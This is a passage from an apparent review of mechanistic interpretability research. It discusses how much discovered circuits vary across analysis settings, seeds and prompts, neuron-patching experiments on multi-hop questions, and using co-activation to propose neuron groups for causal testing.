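*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the method's settings, including the search algorithm and the type of ablation, using only options from published software. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two circuits that each solve this task perfectly. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) kept the method fixed and resampled the prompts. *Certified Circuits* (2026) changed only the random seed of a method designed to find stable circuits in image models.

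| Work | What differed between the circuits | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Mahale | Analysis settings | 4% (median) |
| *All Circuits Lead to Rome* | Two solutions to the same task | 4.1% |
| *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* | Resampled prompts | 56.1% (mean) |
| *Certified Circuits* | Random seed | 97.3% (mean) |

The rows are not directly comparable because the models and methods differ. But Mahale also found that the seed, which selected the prompts in his experiment, mattered less than any other setting. Repeating a search with several seeds but the same method is therefore a weak test.

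Mahale's circuits led to contradictory descriptions. The most common (41%) attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers, and the second most common (28%) attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers. However, his study covers one small model and one task, and about half of the settings produced no circuit. The circuits also weren't arbitrary, since they gave more consistent descriptions than random circuits of the same size.

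Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, using common and rare words. The circuits differed, but a core shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all but the smallest model. The internal representations for common and rare words were also interchangeable. Mahale varied the method instead of the words and found that the circuits also differed in function.

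Some of the instability comes from imprecise methods. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a method that finds circuits that are about as accurate but more consistent across samples of prompts. But different sentence templates still activated different circuits, so part of the variation is real.

Yavuz's second experiment gives more direct evidence about groups of neurons. He asked three small models questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar). He then replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with their values from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In 28 of 32 cases across the three models, this made the intermediate answer (Simba in this example) more likely than the correct one. Replacing the activations of random neurons never did this.

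Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the preference on its own. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. He chose the cutoff between less and more confident cases after looking at some of the data, so the comparison is exploratory.

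The model's confidence could affect whether a group of neurons looks unique. Suppose changing any one of six neurons reduces the right answer's lead by 2 logits, and these reductions add up. If the lead is 3 logits, changing any two neurons reverses it, so there are several pairs with no neurons in common that would work. If the lead is 9 logits, it takes five neurons, and any two sets of five share at least four. The group therefore looks unique only when the model is confident, even though the neurons are the same in both cases.

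Besides repeated runs of Leiden, a useful test of Shilov and colleagues' groups would be to split the ten million prompts in half, build a graph from each half, and match the groups across the two graphs. Researchers could then check whether matched groups contain the same neurons and whether they have the same effects.

How much uniqueness matters depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that several explanations may be acceptable if each one lets people predict or control the model. One effective group may be enough to change a single prediction. But removing a behaviour completely requires finding every group that can produce it, and calling any one of them "the" mechanism would be misleading.

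### Co-activation as a source of candidates

These objections apply to treating joint activity as proof of a function. Joint activity can still be used to propose candidate groups if measuring it takes little compute and the candidates are right often enough. There are about 6 × 10²⁶ ways to choose six neurons from the 86,016 in the layers of the "an" group, far too many to test. The co-occurrence graph reduced these to a list short enough for causal tests.

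A search method can then be judged by how many of its candidate groups survive testing. If one method proposes 10,000 groups and 500 survive (5%), and another proposes 1,000 and 200 survive (20%), the first finds more groups, but the second wastes fewer tests. The number and share of survivors are both useful, as is the survival rate of shuffled groups. Coverage alone doesn't give the share that survive.

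Groups chosen by activation alone had low coverage in Shilov and colleagues' comparison, but Wilam's results are more favourable to selecting neurons by activity. He removed the 5% of neurons that responded most to a Python construct and measured the model's errors where Python's grammar fixes the next token. At the end of the main training run, this did more damage than removing random neurons for 14 of 16 constructs. His method subtracts the response to the same word in other roles, which makes it stricter than ranking neurons by raw activity. Still, 5% is 7,373 neurons, and many of them respond to other constructs too, so random neurons are a weak baseline.

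A group can fail the causal tests and still have a function, since later layers may compensate for its removal. The larger problem is that a search for co-activation misses some groups entirely, such as the separate neurons for singular and plural nouns. If comparing output weights reveals such a group, the causal tests need prompts with singular nouns and prompts with plural nouns.
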